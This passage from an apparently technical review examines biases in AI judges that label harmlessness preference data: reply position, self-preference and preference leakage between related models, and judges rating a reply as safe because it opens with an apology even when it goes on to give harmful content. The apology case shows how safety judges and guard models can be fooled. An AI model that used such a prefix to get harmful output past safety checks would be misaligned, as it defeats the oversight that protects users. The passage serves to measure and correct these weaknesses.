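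Observations mostly fit this. In a systematic study, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that position bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the replies but not on the difference in length (cited in Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*). Zheng and colleagues warn that their test was hard because even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart. However, their judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical, where the model would predict the largest effect. Judges seem able to recognise an exact copy but still rely heavily on position when the wording differs a little.

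In harmlessness data, even a fairly biased judge should usually choose the right label when one response is a refusal and the other gives working hacking instructions. Position is much more likely to decide the label when both responses are refusals. Most pairs are of this kind when the model that writes the responses usually refuses, so position could decide a large share of the labels.

### Why judges lean in different directions

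Nobody has fully explained why some judges favour the first reply and others the second. Zheng and colleagues suspected either the training data or the way language models process text, from left to right. Differences in training are the more likely reason, because nearly all judges process text from left to right, so this alone can't explain why they differ.

The names given to the assistants can also affect the judge's choice. Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants in the prompt to check whether judges were responding to an answer's position or to the assistant's name. Claude-v1's bias towards the first answer fell from 75% of pairs to 11%, and it now favoured the second in 29%. Much of its apparent position bias had been a preference for the name "Assistant A". GPT-4's results barely changed.

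A developer therefore can't rely on published measurements of a judge's position bias. Claude-v1 favoured the response shown first and Claude Haiku 4.5 the one shown second, although they were tested on different tasks. It is safer to run the swap test with the judge, prompt and kind of reply that the project will use, on enough pairs to detect a bias large enough to matter.

### What the remedies cost and what they leave

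| Remedy | Judge calls per pair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Show the replies in random order | 1 | Noisy labels, mainly on close pairs |
| Ask in both orders and average the probabilities | 2 | Labels too close to 0.5 if the bias is strong |
| Ask in both orders and drop inconsistent pairs | 2 | A dataset with few close pairs |
| Ask in both orders and correct the log-odds | 2 | Errors from inexact probabilities near 0 or 1 |
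| Estimate the judge's bias on a swapped sample | Between 1 and 2 | Errors where the bias varies between pairs |

Developers should at least randomise the order of the replies. Otherwise, position can become correlated with some property of the replies. For example, if a developer always lists the newer model's reply first, a judge biased towards the first reply will favour the newer model throughout the dataset, and the reward model can learn to reward that model's style. Random order prevents this correlation. In the worked example, the label for A is then 0.80 half the time and 0.40 the other half. Over many similar pairs it averages 0.60, the same as if the developer had asked about each pair in both orders, but the individual labels are noisier. With hard labels, A wins half the time. Zheng and colleagues recommend random order only for large datasets, where the noise can average out.

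Asking twice doubles the number of calls, but AI labels are so cheap that the added cost is rarely a good reason to avoid it. Labelling a dataset as large as Bai and colleagues' twice would cost less than $4,000.

Dropping the inconsistent pairs wastes some of that money. In Zhang and colleagues' data, it would remove 142 of the 1,000 pairs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge, 329 with GPT-4o-mini and 908 with Claude Haiku 4.5. It mostly removes close pairs, which a reward model needs to learn finer distinctions. Zheng and colleagues instead count an inconsistent pair as a tie. This keeps the pair but still loses information. For example, the pair in the worked example would get 0.5 instead of its corrected label of 0.62.

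The surviving labels can also be wrong, since a judge can make the same mistake in both orders. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% by adding three solved examples to the prompt. They didn't adopt the longer prompt, which made each call four times as expensive, and they cautioned that higher consistency may not mean higher accuracy.

Another idea is to pool verdicts from several judges, which Zhang and colleagues suggest cancels out the judges' position biases. But their three judges all tended to favour the response shown second, so a panel of them would too if it saw each pair in only one order.

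### Statistical models of the bias

A developer can estimate b from many comparisons at once instead of correcting each pair separately. *DIAL* does this with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula. The log-odds that a judge prefers chatbot A's answer to chatbot B's are A's score minus B's score, plus b if A's answer comes first, or minus b if it comes second. Each judge has its own b. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from their 21 judges, excluded ties because the model doesn't account for them, and found position effects that differed widely in size and even in sign.

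A developer can sometimes estimate b, the judge's bias toward the first response, without swapping any pair. Suppose a judge compares chatbots X, Y and Z, with X shown before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. The differences in quality cancel because (X − Y) + (Y − Z) + (Z − X) = 0, so the three log-odds of preferring the first response add up to 3b. The method fails if the comparisons can't separate quality from position, for example when X always comes first and the other chatbots are never compared with each other.

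To test how well this works with unbalanced data, Cai and colleagues took the five judges most sensitive to order and kept only 5% of the swapped comparisons. A model that ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while *DIAL* remained stable. *DIAL* was also stable when the team added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time.

*DIAL* ranks chatbots, however, and a reward model needs labels for individual pairs of replies. Those pairs rarely form loops, since each reply usually appears in only one of them. A developer could still use the idea by swapping the order in a sample of pairs to estimate b, then having the judge compare each remaining pair once and subtracting b from the log-odds for the first reply. If b is 0.90 and the judge gives A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first, the corrected log-odds are 1.39 − 0.90 = 0.49, which again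 gives a label of 0.62.

This shortcut assumes that b is the same for every pair. Cai and colleagues simulated judges whose position effect varied between pairs. As the variation grew, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings fell from 0.98 to 0.93, which was still better than the 0.89 they got from a small set of human labels alone. But a ranking draws on thousands of comparisons, so errors in b can partly cancel, which can't happen with an individual label. If the true b for a pair were 1.90 instead of 0.90, its corrected log-odds would be off by 1.

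*BayesJudge* is closer to what a developer of preference data needs, because it estimates the probability that A wins, B wins or the two tie for each pair. It needs only the judge's verdicts in both orders, not its probabilities, and it can also use human labels. Its uncertainty estimates have some value, since they had a correlation of 0.40 with the disagreement among eight human raters.

The method may understate strong biases. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues gave one judge a position effect that corresponds to a b of 4.0, and the method estimated 2.8. That is 30% too low, although they describe the recovery as accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5's true bias could therefore be stronger than the estimate of −4.7. The researchers have not yet tested whether using these probabilities improves training data.

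For most developers, asking the judge in both orders and combining the answers looks like the better choice. It doesn't assume that the bias is constant, and a more elaborate model saves little. A statistical model is more useful for an existing dataset that was labelled in a single order, if the same judge is still available to label a sample with the order swapped.

AI judges can still disagree with people after position bias is removed. After *DIAL* corrected for order, the judges' shared ranking of chatbots still failed a statistical test against human preferences on non-English prompts. The ranking passed when *DIAL* fitted it to those prompts separately.

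### The order of options in a scoring rubric

Scoring each reply alone avoids the effect of reply order, but the scores in the rubric are also listed in an order. A rubric might describe five scores, from 1 for harmless to 5 for severely harmful. Xu and colleagues point out that this amounts to a multiple-choice question, and that a judge may favour an option because of its place in the list.

One study tested six open-weight models by giving them each rubric with its scores in ten orders: 1-2-3-4-5, its four rotations (such as 2-3-4-5-1), and the reverse of each of those five. Each score appears in each place twice, so an unbiased judge would choose each place 20% of the time, whatever scores the texts deserve. On 1,600 ratings of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the score in last place 31.4% of the time and the one in first place only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured first place, choosing it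 27.8% of the time and last place 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time.

Larger models were less biased in the PaLM 2 family, but Gemma-3-27B showed stronger position bias than the 12B version. The bias persisted whether the rubric had two, three, five or nine scores.

Xu and colleagues did not test rubrics for harm, but a judge that leans towards the last option will tend to overstate harm if the most harmful category comes last. In practice the size of the shift varies between replies, so it can change which reply in a pair wins, whereas an equal shift would not. When the team compared four chatbots' answers to the same prompt, changing the order of the rubric changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts.

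Changing the order of the criteria also changed the scores when a judge rated several qualities, such as coherence and relevance, separately in response to a single prompt. A developer who asks for harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness scores in one call could face the same problem.

The remedy is to shuffle the list, ask several times and average the scores. Random orders worked about as well as the balanced set of ten. For judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with human ratings gained from ten, and five gave about 85%. The benefit depended on how biased the judge was. On the news summaries, averaging over the ten orders raised the correlation with human ratings by 0.083 for GPT-OSS-20B, but by only 0.018 for GPT-OSS-120B.

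## Self-preference: when the judge is related to the model that wrote a response

Averaging a judge's log-odds over both orders of a pair corrects for a preference for one position, but not for a preference for one author. Suppose a judge would give reply A log-odds of 0.5 on content alone, but the judge wrote reply B, and this lowers A's log-odds by 0.9. The average over both orders is then −0.4, so the label for A is 0.40 instead of 0.62. Swapping the order doesn't reveal this bias because reply B has the same author in both positions.

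Researchers call it self-preference when a judge rates its own responses, or those of related models, higher than their quality warrants. A strong model that prefers its own answer because the answer is better is not showing self-preference.

### Separating bias from quality

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had several models compare their own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, chose its own answers 93.0% of the time, and a panel of three other models chose them almost as often (92.4%). DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B chose its own answers only 53.8% of the time, but the panel chose them less often still (49.0%). Relative to the panel's choices, DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B therefore favoured its own answers more than QwQ-32B did.

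The team's measure, the DBG score, is the difference between the biased judge and a "gold" judge that stands in for the truth. It builds on the Bradley-Terry formula. Let δ be the true quality gap between the judge's own answer and the other one, and let b be the boost that the judge gives its own. Then

DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)], where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The first term is the probability that the judge picks its own answer, and the second is the probability that an unbiased judge would pick it. If the answers are equally good and b is 0.5, the score is 0.62 − 0.50, or 12 points. If the judge's own answer is far better, with a δ of 3, the same b adds only about 2 points, because an unbiased judge would already pick that answer about 95% of the time. DBG scores are therefore hard to compare across unevenly matched pairs of models.

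Nobody can observe δ, so Chen and colleagues estimated the unbiased win rate from the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They used 500 examples from each of three datasets, covering general instructions, translation and truthfulness. On 100 pairs that people also labelled, the panel agreed with them 74% of the time. The panel gave the stronger model 66% of the wins, and the people gave it 63%. Because the panel's vote is only an approximate standard, a DBG score of one or two points doesn't mean much.

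A large DBG score can also mislead, because a weak model that judges at random will score high without favouring itself. Suppose the panel gives such a model 8% of the wins. Judging at random, the model would give itself 50%, for a DBG score of 42 points. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points and the 14B version only 2.1, from which the team concludes that larger models are less biased. Random judging could account for almost all of the 0.5B model's score.

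*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing how often a judge votes for its own inferior answer with how often it votes for a similarly inferior answer from another model. Only the excess counts as self-preference. If a judge wrongly picks its own answer 40% of the time and the other model's 35% of the time, its self-preference is 5 percentage points, and the remaining 35 are ordinary error.

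*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that capable models mostly prefer their own answers for good reason. Worryingly, it also finds that stronger models are more likely to stick with their own answer when it is wrong and the other is right. However, a strong model gets mainly the hardest questions wrong, and those are also the hardest to judge, so without the stricter comparison it is unclear how much of the effect is self-preference.

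### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, try to remove the quality gap instead of estimating it. In their study, 20 models answered 100 everyday questions, and GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers count as equal if their average scores differ by at most 0.25. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking both recommend cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it.

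Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that contained its own answer and an equally good one from another model. The team counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders. As a baseline, the same judge compared two equally good answers from other models, one of which the team had designated as the target. The self-preference score is the rate at which the judge chose its own answer minus the rate at which it chose the target.

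A judge with no favourite should pick the target in about half of its consistent verdicts. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked the target 43.4% of the time, so it was consistent on roughly 87% of those pairs. It picked its own answers 74.1% of the time. If it was equally consistent on the pairs that included its own answers, it picked the other model's answer only about 13% of the time.

| Judge | Chose its own answer in both orders | Chose the target in both orders | Self-preference, in points |
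|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three scored close to zero. A judge can also score near zero because it is unreliable. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored −0.1 because its verdict almost always changed when the order of the answers changed. The team therefore checked whether each model could pick the better answer when the gap in quality between the two was at least 2.5 points. Thirteen did so at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured themselves, four favoured others and three were roughly neutral, so a judge that can usually identify the better answer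 may still be biased.

Subtracting the baseline probably doesn't remove the effect of a judge's general taste in style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. If a judge favors bulleted lists and uses more of them than other models do, it will choose its own answers more often than the baseline even if it can't recognize them as its own. The score is best read as a measure of how much the judge prefers answers like its own, whatever the cause. Developers still need to know this, because the preference skews the labels either way.

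The negative scores depend heavily on the two models used to decide which answers were equally good. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate Claude's answers, the rival answers rated as equal are actually better, and Claude is right to choose them. Three experts who grouped answers by quality agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs, which leaves room for such errors.

### Four explanations, and how well they hold up

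Recognising its own text may contribute to a judge's self-preference, but a judge can also favour related text without recognising it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that judges can recognise their own text and linked this ability to self-preference, as Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Self-Attribution Bias*. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked three judges to identify answers from models trained on the judges' own output. Shown two answers side by side, the judges were right 30% to 52% of the time, which is about as good as guessing or worse. Yet in most of the team's comparisons, the judges favoured those models.

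Telling a judge who wrote a response can bias its score even when it cannot recognise the source itself. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges score selections instead of written text, so that style could not reveal the source. When the judges did not know the source, self-preference disappeared, and they scored their own selections slightly lower than others'. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, even when the label was false. The labels did not name any model, so a developer should leave every mention of authorship out of the judge's prompt.

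Another explanation is that judges favour text that is predictable to them. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive word. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that judges give higher scores to low-perplexity text, and suggested that self-preference is one result of this broader tendency. On this account, a judge would favour a person's text equally if it were as predictable.

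Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested whether predictability explains a related bias, the preference of many judges for answers in English. For the judge M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between its preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Even when two answers were equally predictable, the judge was more likely to choose an English one over a Chinese one. This doesn't rule out perplexity as a cause of self-preference, because the test concerned language rather than authorship, and noise in the perplexity measurements would weaken any correlation. But it suggests that predictability is one cause among several.

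Shared style is the explanation with the best experimental support, because researchers can change style and measure the effect. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in a pair in the same style. An "attractive" style lowered the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and a humorous style lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 8.4 to 5.9. Rewriting may also blur real differences in quality, but a comparison using an embedding model showed little change in the answers' meaning. The remaining bias must come from content, errors of judgment or traces of style that survived the rewrite.

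Two models can also develop similar preferences by training on the same data. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, and had each judge its own answers against the other's. The DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the developers' own chat versions, which were trained on different data. The two fine-tuned models probably wrote more similar answers, which left less for either to favour, so the lower scores do not show that shared training made either model a fairer judge. Both might still favour the UltraChat style when judging against a third model with a different style.

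### Preference leakage

Training data can therefore make a judge related to another model. If a developer fine-tunes a small model on answers written by GPT-4o, the small model's answers become more like GPT-4o's. When GPT-4o is the judge, it may then score those answers too highly. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage.

To measure it, they had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of a base model on each set of answers, which gave them one "student" per generator. Then they compared the students in pairs, using the two related generators as judges. For each student, they calculated

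excess = (win rate from its related judge − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges

The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate from its own judge exceeds its average win rate from both judges, averaged over the two students. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, each student averages 50%. Since 60% is a fifth more than 50%, the leakage score is 20%. A positive score shows that each judge rates its own student higher than the other judge does, but not which judge is more accurate.

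With Mistral-7B as the base model, leakage was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% between LLaMA and Gemini, but −0.1% between GPT-4o and LLaMA. The pattern was the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. All the large effects involve Gemini, so GPT-4o and LLaMA may have similar preferences, and judges from different companies are not necessarily independent.

The team then varied the relationship between judge and generator, using GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students.

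| Relationship between judge and generator | Leakage on Arena-Hard | Leakage on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

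In the middle rows, a student trained on the judge's answers writes new answers, and a second student is trained on those. The extra round of training removes almost none of the effect, even when the prompts are new.

Family membership matters much less than this kind of descent. In the same-series test, GPT-4-turbo and Gemini-1.5-Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash. In the different-series test, the judges were the older GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.0-Pro. A company name is therefore a poor guide to relatedness, because a rival's model trained on the judge's output could be more closely related to the judge than the judge's own predecessor is. Similarly, studies reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favour models that behave like them as well as models from their own family.

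Leakage also grew steadily with the share of generated answers in the training data, with no clear safe threshold. It was weakest on mathematics and stronger on writing and programming, where more than one answer can be good.

The test most relevant to preference data is one in which the generators wrote none of the students' training answers. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on human-written answers, sampled two responses from it per prompt, and had each generator choose between them. They then trained students on these choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Leakage averaged 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when students were trained to imitate the generators' answers. So a judge passes on some of its preferences through its labels alone, though far less than through the answers it writes.

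These results show that judges disagree, but GPT-4's preference for its students also led to errors by human standards. Li and colleagues collected human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's output, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. The share of cases where GPT-4 wrongly chose the student was 17.8 percentage points higher than the share where it wrongly chose the other model.

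### What this means for harmlessness labels

Whether self-preference can distort a harmlessness dataset depends first on where the replies came from. Bai and colleagues sampled both replies in each pair from the model they were training, so even if the judge is closely related to that model, any preference for its replies applies to both and cancels out. The pairs that Lee and colleagues took from Anthropic's dataset carried little risk because their judge was a Google model.

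A preference for familiar phrasing does not cancel out in this way. Suppose a model produces two refusals of the wifi request. One begins "I can't help with that", and the other begins by explaining why breaking into a network is wrong. A judge that would itself begin with the explanation may prefer the second refusal because it finds the wording more predictable. Over thousands of pairs, the reward model would learn to favour the judge's way of refusing. This may be harmless, or even what the developer wants, but the labels would record a difference in phrasing as a difference in safety.

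The risk is greater when each pair contains a cautious model's refusal and a harmful reply from a model trained only to be helpful. A judge related to the helpful model is biased towards the harmful reply. If the judge is related to the cautious model instead, the labels look excellent because its bias favours the right answer. That makes it even easier for the reward model to learn the cautious model's style instead of harmlessness.

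Scoring each reply alone does not remove self-preference. Yang and colleagues suspect that this method is more prone to the bias, because one familiar cue can raise a reply's score on every criterion.

Little is known about how large these effects are for harm. Chen and colleagues tested helpfulness and truthfulness, Yang and colleagues used everyday questions, and Li and colleagues used two general benchmarks. The studies that cover safety include it mainly as a secondary check.

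*CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on child safety, used frontier models both to answer questions and to grade the answers. It found no strong tendency for judges to give models from their own family lower failure rates than other judges gave them. This is the most direct evidence on harm, and it is mildly reassuring, but the study did not match answers for quality, so a modest bias could have gone unnoticed.

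*MHSafeEval* (2026) offers weaker evidence. It compared harm verdicts from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AI counsellors in mental-health conversations. The judges agreed on 60.3% of replies by a GPT-3.5 counsellor and 61.9% of those by a Gemini 2.5 counsellor. The paper argues that self-preference would have raised agreement on the GPT-3.5 counsellor. But self-preference could just as well have lowered agreement, if GPT-4o-mini was lenient with that counsellor and the Gemini judge was not. Agreement was also close to chance for five of the eight counsellors, so the two judges were hardly measuring the same thing.

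*Safer or Luckier?* (2025), which tests AI judges on safety comparisons, notes that its judges sometimes assessed models from their own families and that this could have affected the results, but it doesn't estimate by how much. Khullar and colleagues provide firmer evidence that attribution affects harm ratings, finding that models tend to rate the same text as less harmful when the conversation presents it as their own.

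Self-preference probably rarely decides a comparison between a refusal and working hacking instructions, because the effect of content is too large. Position rarely decides one for the same reason. Pairs of refusals differ mainly in tone, detail and wording, like the general comparisons in which researchers have measured self-preference. Judging them is also more subjective, and Li and colleagues found the most leakage in subjective comparisons.

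### Choosing a judge and correcting its labels

The simplest precaution is to use a judge that is unrelated to the models that wrote the replies. This takes little extra work but is hard to verify, because developers seldom disclose whose output they trained on. A developer can at least rule out judges known to be related: the same model, its descendants, and models from the same series. Running a test like that of Yang and colleagues on the exact version of the judge would also help, because self-preference can differ widely between versions. It was 2.4 points for DeepSeek-V3-0324 but 22.6 for the later DeepSeek-V3.2.

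Using an unrelated judge helps less when all the replies come from one model. No judge can then favour one source over another, and any judge, related or not, can still favour phrasing that is familiar to it.

Using judges from several families works better when the replies come from several models. Suppose a pair has one reply from family X and one from family Y, and the judges come from X, Y and Z. The X and Y judges lean towards opposite replies, and the Z judge is related to neither model. This fails if all three judges learned from the output of the same popular model. Giving some judges more weight than others can also help. In *CAREBench*, a weighted combination of judges reached a kappa of 0.55 with human annotators, compared with 0.50 for a simple average.

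*UDA* (unsupervised debiasing alignment; Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement among judges to correct each one. The method builds on Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A model gains points when it wins a comparison and loses points when it loses, and unexpected results change the ratings more. Ten models answered 500 prompts and judged each other's answers, producing 450,000 verdicts. Without correction, each judge produces its own set of ratings.

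For every comparison, a small neural network receives numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt, which it can use to detect which answer is more like the judge's. It then replaces the judge's verdict with a soft label and sets how far the comparison moves the ratings. Training pulls each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten, so the method needs no human labels.

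Before the correction, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average rating from the other judges. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above. On 100 new prompts with human labels, the average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ones rose from 0.65 to 0.81, but averaging the ten judges' original ratings gave a correlation of 0.89. A developer who can run ten judges should therefore average their ratings. *UDA* makes more sense for someone who trains the network once and then wants to use a single judge.

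The team's theoretical argument shows what agreement can and can't do. In a simplified model of the method, each judge's new bias is a mixture of its old bias and the average bias:

new bias = α × old bias + (1 − α) × average bias

Suppose three judges overrate a model by 60, −30 and 0 points, an average of 10. With α at 0.5, the new biases are 35, −10 and 5. Their total size falls from 90 to 50, although the judge that had no bias now overrates the model by 5 points. If the original biases are 60, 50 and 40, the new ones are 55, 50 and 45. The judges agree more closely, but the total is still 150. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reinforce a bias that most judges share.

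This went wrong in one of their experiments, when they removed the judge's own answer from the network's input so that it could no longer detect which reply resembled the judge's. The judges then agreed with one another more than under the full method, but their average correlation with human ratings fell from an initial 0.65 to 0.51. If the judges all treated refusing as always safe, the error would be especially hard to catch by measuring agreement alone, because a developer would see an improvement.

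Changing the judge's prompt has had mixed results. Yang and colleagues asked judges to pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority verdict. Across four strongly biased judges, this reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, with a 69.9% reduction for LongCat-Flash-Chat and much smaller ones for the others. Having the judges explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse. A developer could similarly split harm into separate questions, such as how dangerous the information is and what tone the refusal takes, but the team did not test this.

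Li and colleagues compared several remedies on their human-labelled pairs, where GPT-4 initially had an error gap of 17.8 points in favour of its students. Written reasoning reduced the gap to 15.6. Paraphrasing the responses did not reduce it (18.7), although neutralising style had nearly halved leakage between GPT and Gemini judges in another of the team's tests. The most effective remedy was to estimate the bias on a separate set of examples and adjust the judge's scores for it, which cut the gap to 7.3. For harmlessness, those examples would have to include close pairs from the same models that supply the training data, because a correction learned from obvious cases would be of little use for comparing two refusals.

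## Apologies and refusals that judges count as safe

Unlike a reply's position or author, an opening apology is evidence of whether the reply is harmful. Chat models usually refuse dangerous requests with a sentence like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", so a reply that opens this way is probably safe. A judge that relies on the opening alone will be right about most replies, but it will wrongly label as safe a reply that apologises and then explains how to break into a neighbour's wifi.

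### How a phrase comes to stand for safety

The training data of guard models show how a model could learn this shortcut. Guard models label text as harmful or harmless, and companies use them to filter what a chatbot receives and writes. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports label counts for two widely used training datasets. In WildGuardMix, half of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals (10,651), and every refusal is labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful".

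The imbalance arises because people often collect the safe responses for such datasets from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and the harmful ones from models without it. Hardly any responses refuse and then give harmful content. A classifier that ignored everything after the refusal would make no mistakes on WildGuardMix's refusals, so training does little to make it use the text that follows.

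If every preference pair sets an apologetic refusal against a harmful answer, the harmless reply is always the one that apologises, so a judge will agree with human labels equally often whether it relies on the apology or the absence of harm. *Safer or Luckier?* gives the example of a labelled dataset in which 80% of the safe responses contain an apology. A judge could score well there without recognising harm. To find out what a judge relies on, a researcher has to change the apology and leave the harm as it is.

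### Comparing replies with altered copies

*Safer or Luckier?* tests 11 judges from five model families. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts, and five chatbots supplied the answers, giving 2,303 pairs of answers. Half of the pairs (1,152) concern child sexual abuse material. Another 484 concern sexually explicit content, 428 toxicity, 131 misinformation and 108 self-harm, so the overall results provide little evidence about the last two. For each pair, the judge is asked to pick the safer answer or declare a tie.

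The team altered the replies in five ways. They put an apology before the reply, added an invented source, added a closing offer of further help, had a model reword it at greater length, or swapped the order of the pair. In one example, the user requests ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The altered reply first apologizes and declines to respond, then gives the tweets.

In the tie test, the judge compares each reply with an altered copy of that reply. Both contain the same harm, so the right verdict is a tie. The score is the percentage of verdicts for the altered copy minus the percentage for the original. A judge that always declared a tie would score zero, and so would one that chose at random.

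The win-rate test is closer to real labelling. The judge compares replies from two chatbots before and after the team alters all of one chatbot's replies, and the score is the change in that chatbot's win rate, in percentage points. Except when testing position, the team averages the results over both orders of the replies.

| Judge | Apology, tie test | Apology, win-rate test | Position, win-rate test | Human agreement |
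|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −4 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +76 | +12 | −23 | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | +4 | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −16 | 70% |
| Mistral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | −1 | 65% |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −12 | 68% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 | 62% |
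| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 | 62% |

A positive position score means that the judge favours the reply shown first.

Nine of the 11 judges rated a reply as safer when it began with an apology, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. Command R Plus nearly always correctly rated the reply as equally safe with or without the apology, while Command R rated it as less safe with the apology.

The apology scores are much lower in the win-rate test, and the log-odds reasoning from position bias explains why. In the tie test, nothing else separates the two replies, so even a slight boost from the apology settles the verdict. A score of 97 shows that GPT-4 Turbo uses the apology very consistently, but not how much weight the apology carries. In the win-rate test, an apology changes the verdict only if the two replies were already close. Adding an apology to a refusal that already has one probably also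 changes little.

A shift of 15 percentage points is still large. If two chatbots were equally safe and would otherwise each win half the time, the apologetic one would win 65% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that win rate corresponds to a score lead of 0.62.

Both tests pool harmful replies with safe ones, although a judge's errors on the two matter differently to a developer. Preferring the apologetic copy of a safe reply makes the label wrong only about style, but preferring the apologetic copy of the chemtrail tweets gives the reply credit for withholding content that it then provides.

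### Sources, length and order

Invented sources made replies look less safe to the judges. The team had expected the opposite, because safe answers about misinformation often cite sources. In the win-rate test, no judge clearly favoured replies with invented sources, and adding them lowered a chatbot's win rate by up to 8 points. The paper does not settle why. The judges may have been partly right, since chemtrail tweets that claim Wikipedia's support are more misleading than the same tweets without it, so adding invented sources may make a reply somewhat more harmful.

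In the win-rate test, length moved no judge by more than 2.5 points. In the tie test, most judges that reacted to length preferred the shorter version, and GPT-4 Turbo reacted most strongly, at −25. On general tasks, researchers have often found that judges favour longer answers, but those answers could also contain more information. Here the team told the rewording model to add none. That model was Command R, so self-preference could have affected the scores of the two Command R judges. A developer labelling for harmlessness can probably worry less about padding than about apologies, but when a reply is longer because it gives more detail, that detail can itself be harmful. Closing offers of help had even less effect than padding, at most about 2 points in the win-rate test.

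The order of the replies changed win rates more than apologies did for seven of the 11 judges. A developer can correct for most of the order effect by asking the judge in both orders, but this doesn't correct for the effect of an apology, because the apology is part of the reply in both orders.

### Human agreement does not reveal the shortcut

The judges agreed with the human labels on 62% to 71% of pairs. Agreement was highest on child sexual abuse material, at 66% to 78%, and lowest on self-harm, where no judge reached 60%.

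These figures probably understate how well the judges recognise harm. The team encouraged the annotators to choose the better-written reply when two were equally safe, and to declare a tie only when the replies were very similar. It told the judges to declare a tie whenever two replies were equally safe. A judge that correctly declared a tie between a curt refusal and a thoughtful one would therefore often have disagreed with the annotators. The team also gave the annotators training and a detailed rubric, but gave the judges neither. Noise in the human labels is less likely to explain the disagreement, at least for child sexual abuse material, where two specialists labelled each pair and agreed 97% of the time.

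A judge's agreement with people is a poor guide to whether an apology can fool it. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 69% of pairs and scored +76 in the tie test, while Command R Plus agreed on only 62% and scored −2. A developer who chose between them by human agreement would pick GPT-4o-mini, which is much easier to fool. Favouring apologies may even have raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement, if most of the safe replies in the dataset contained an apology.

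### Newer evidence from guard models

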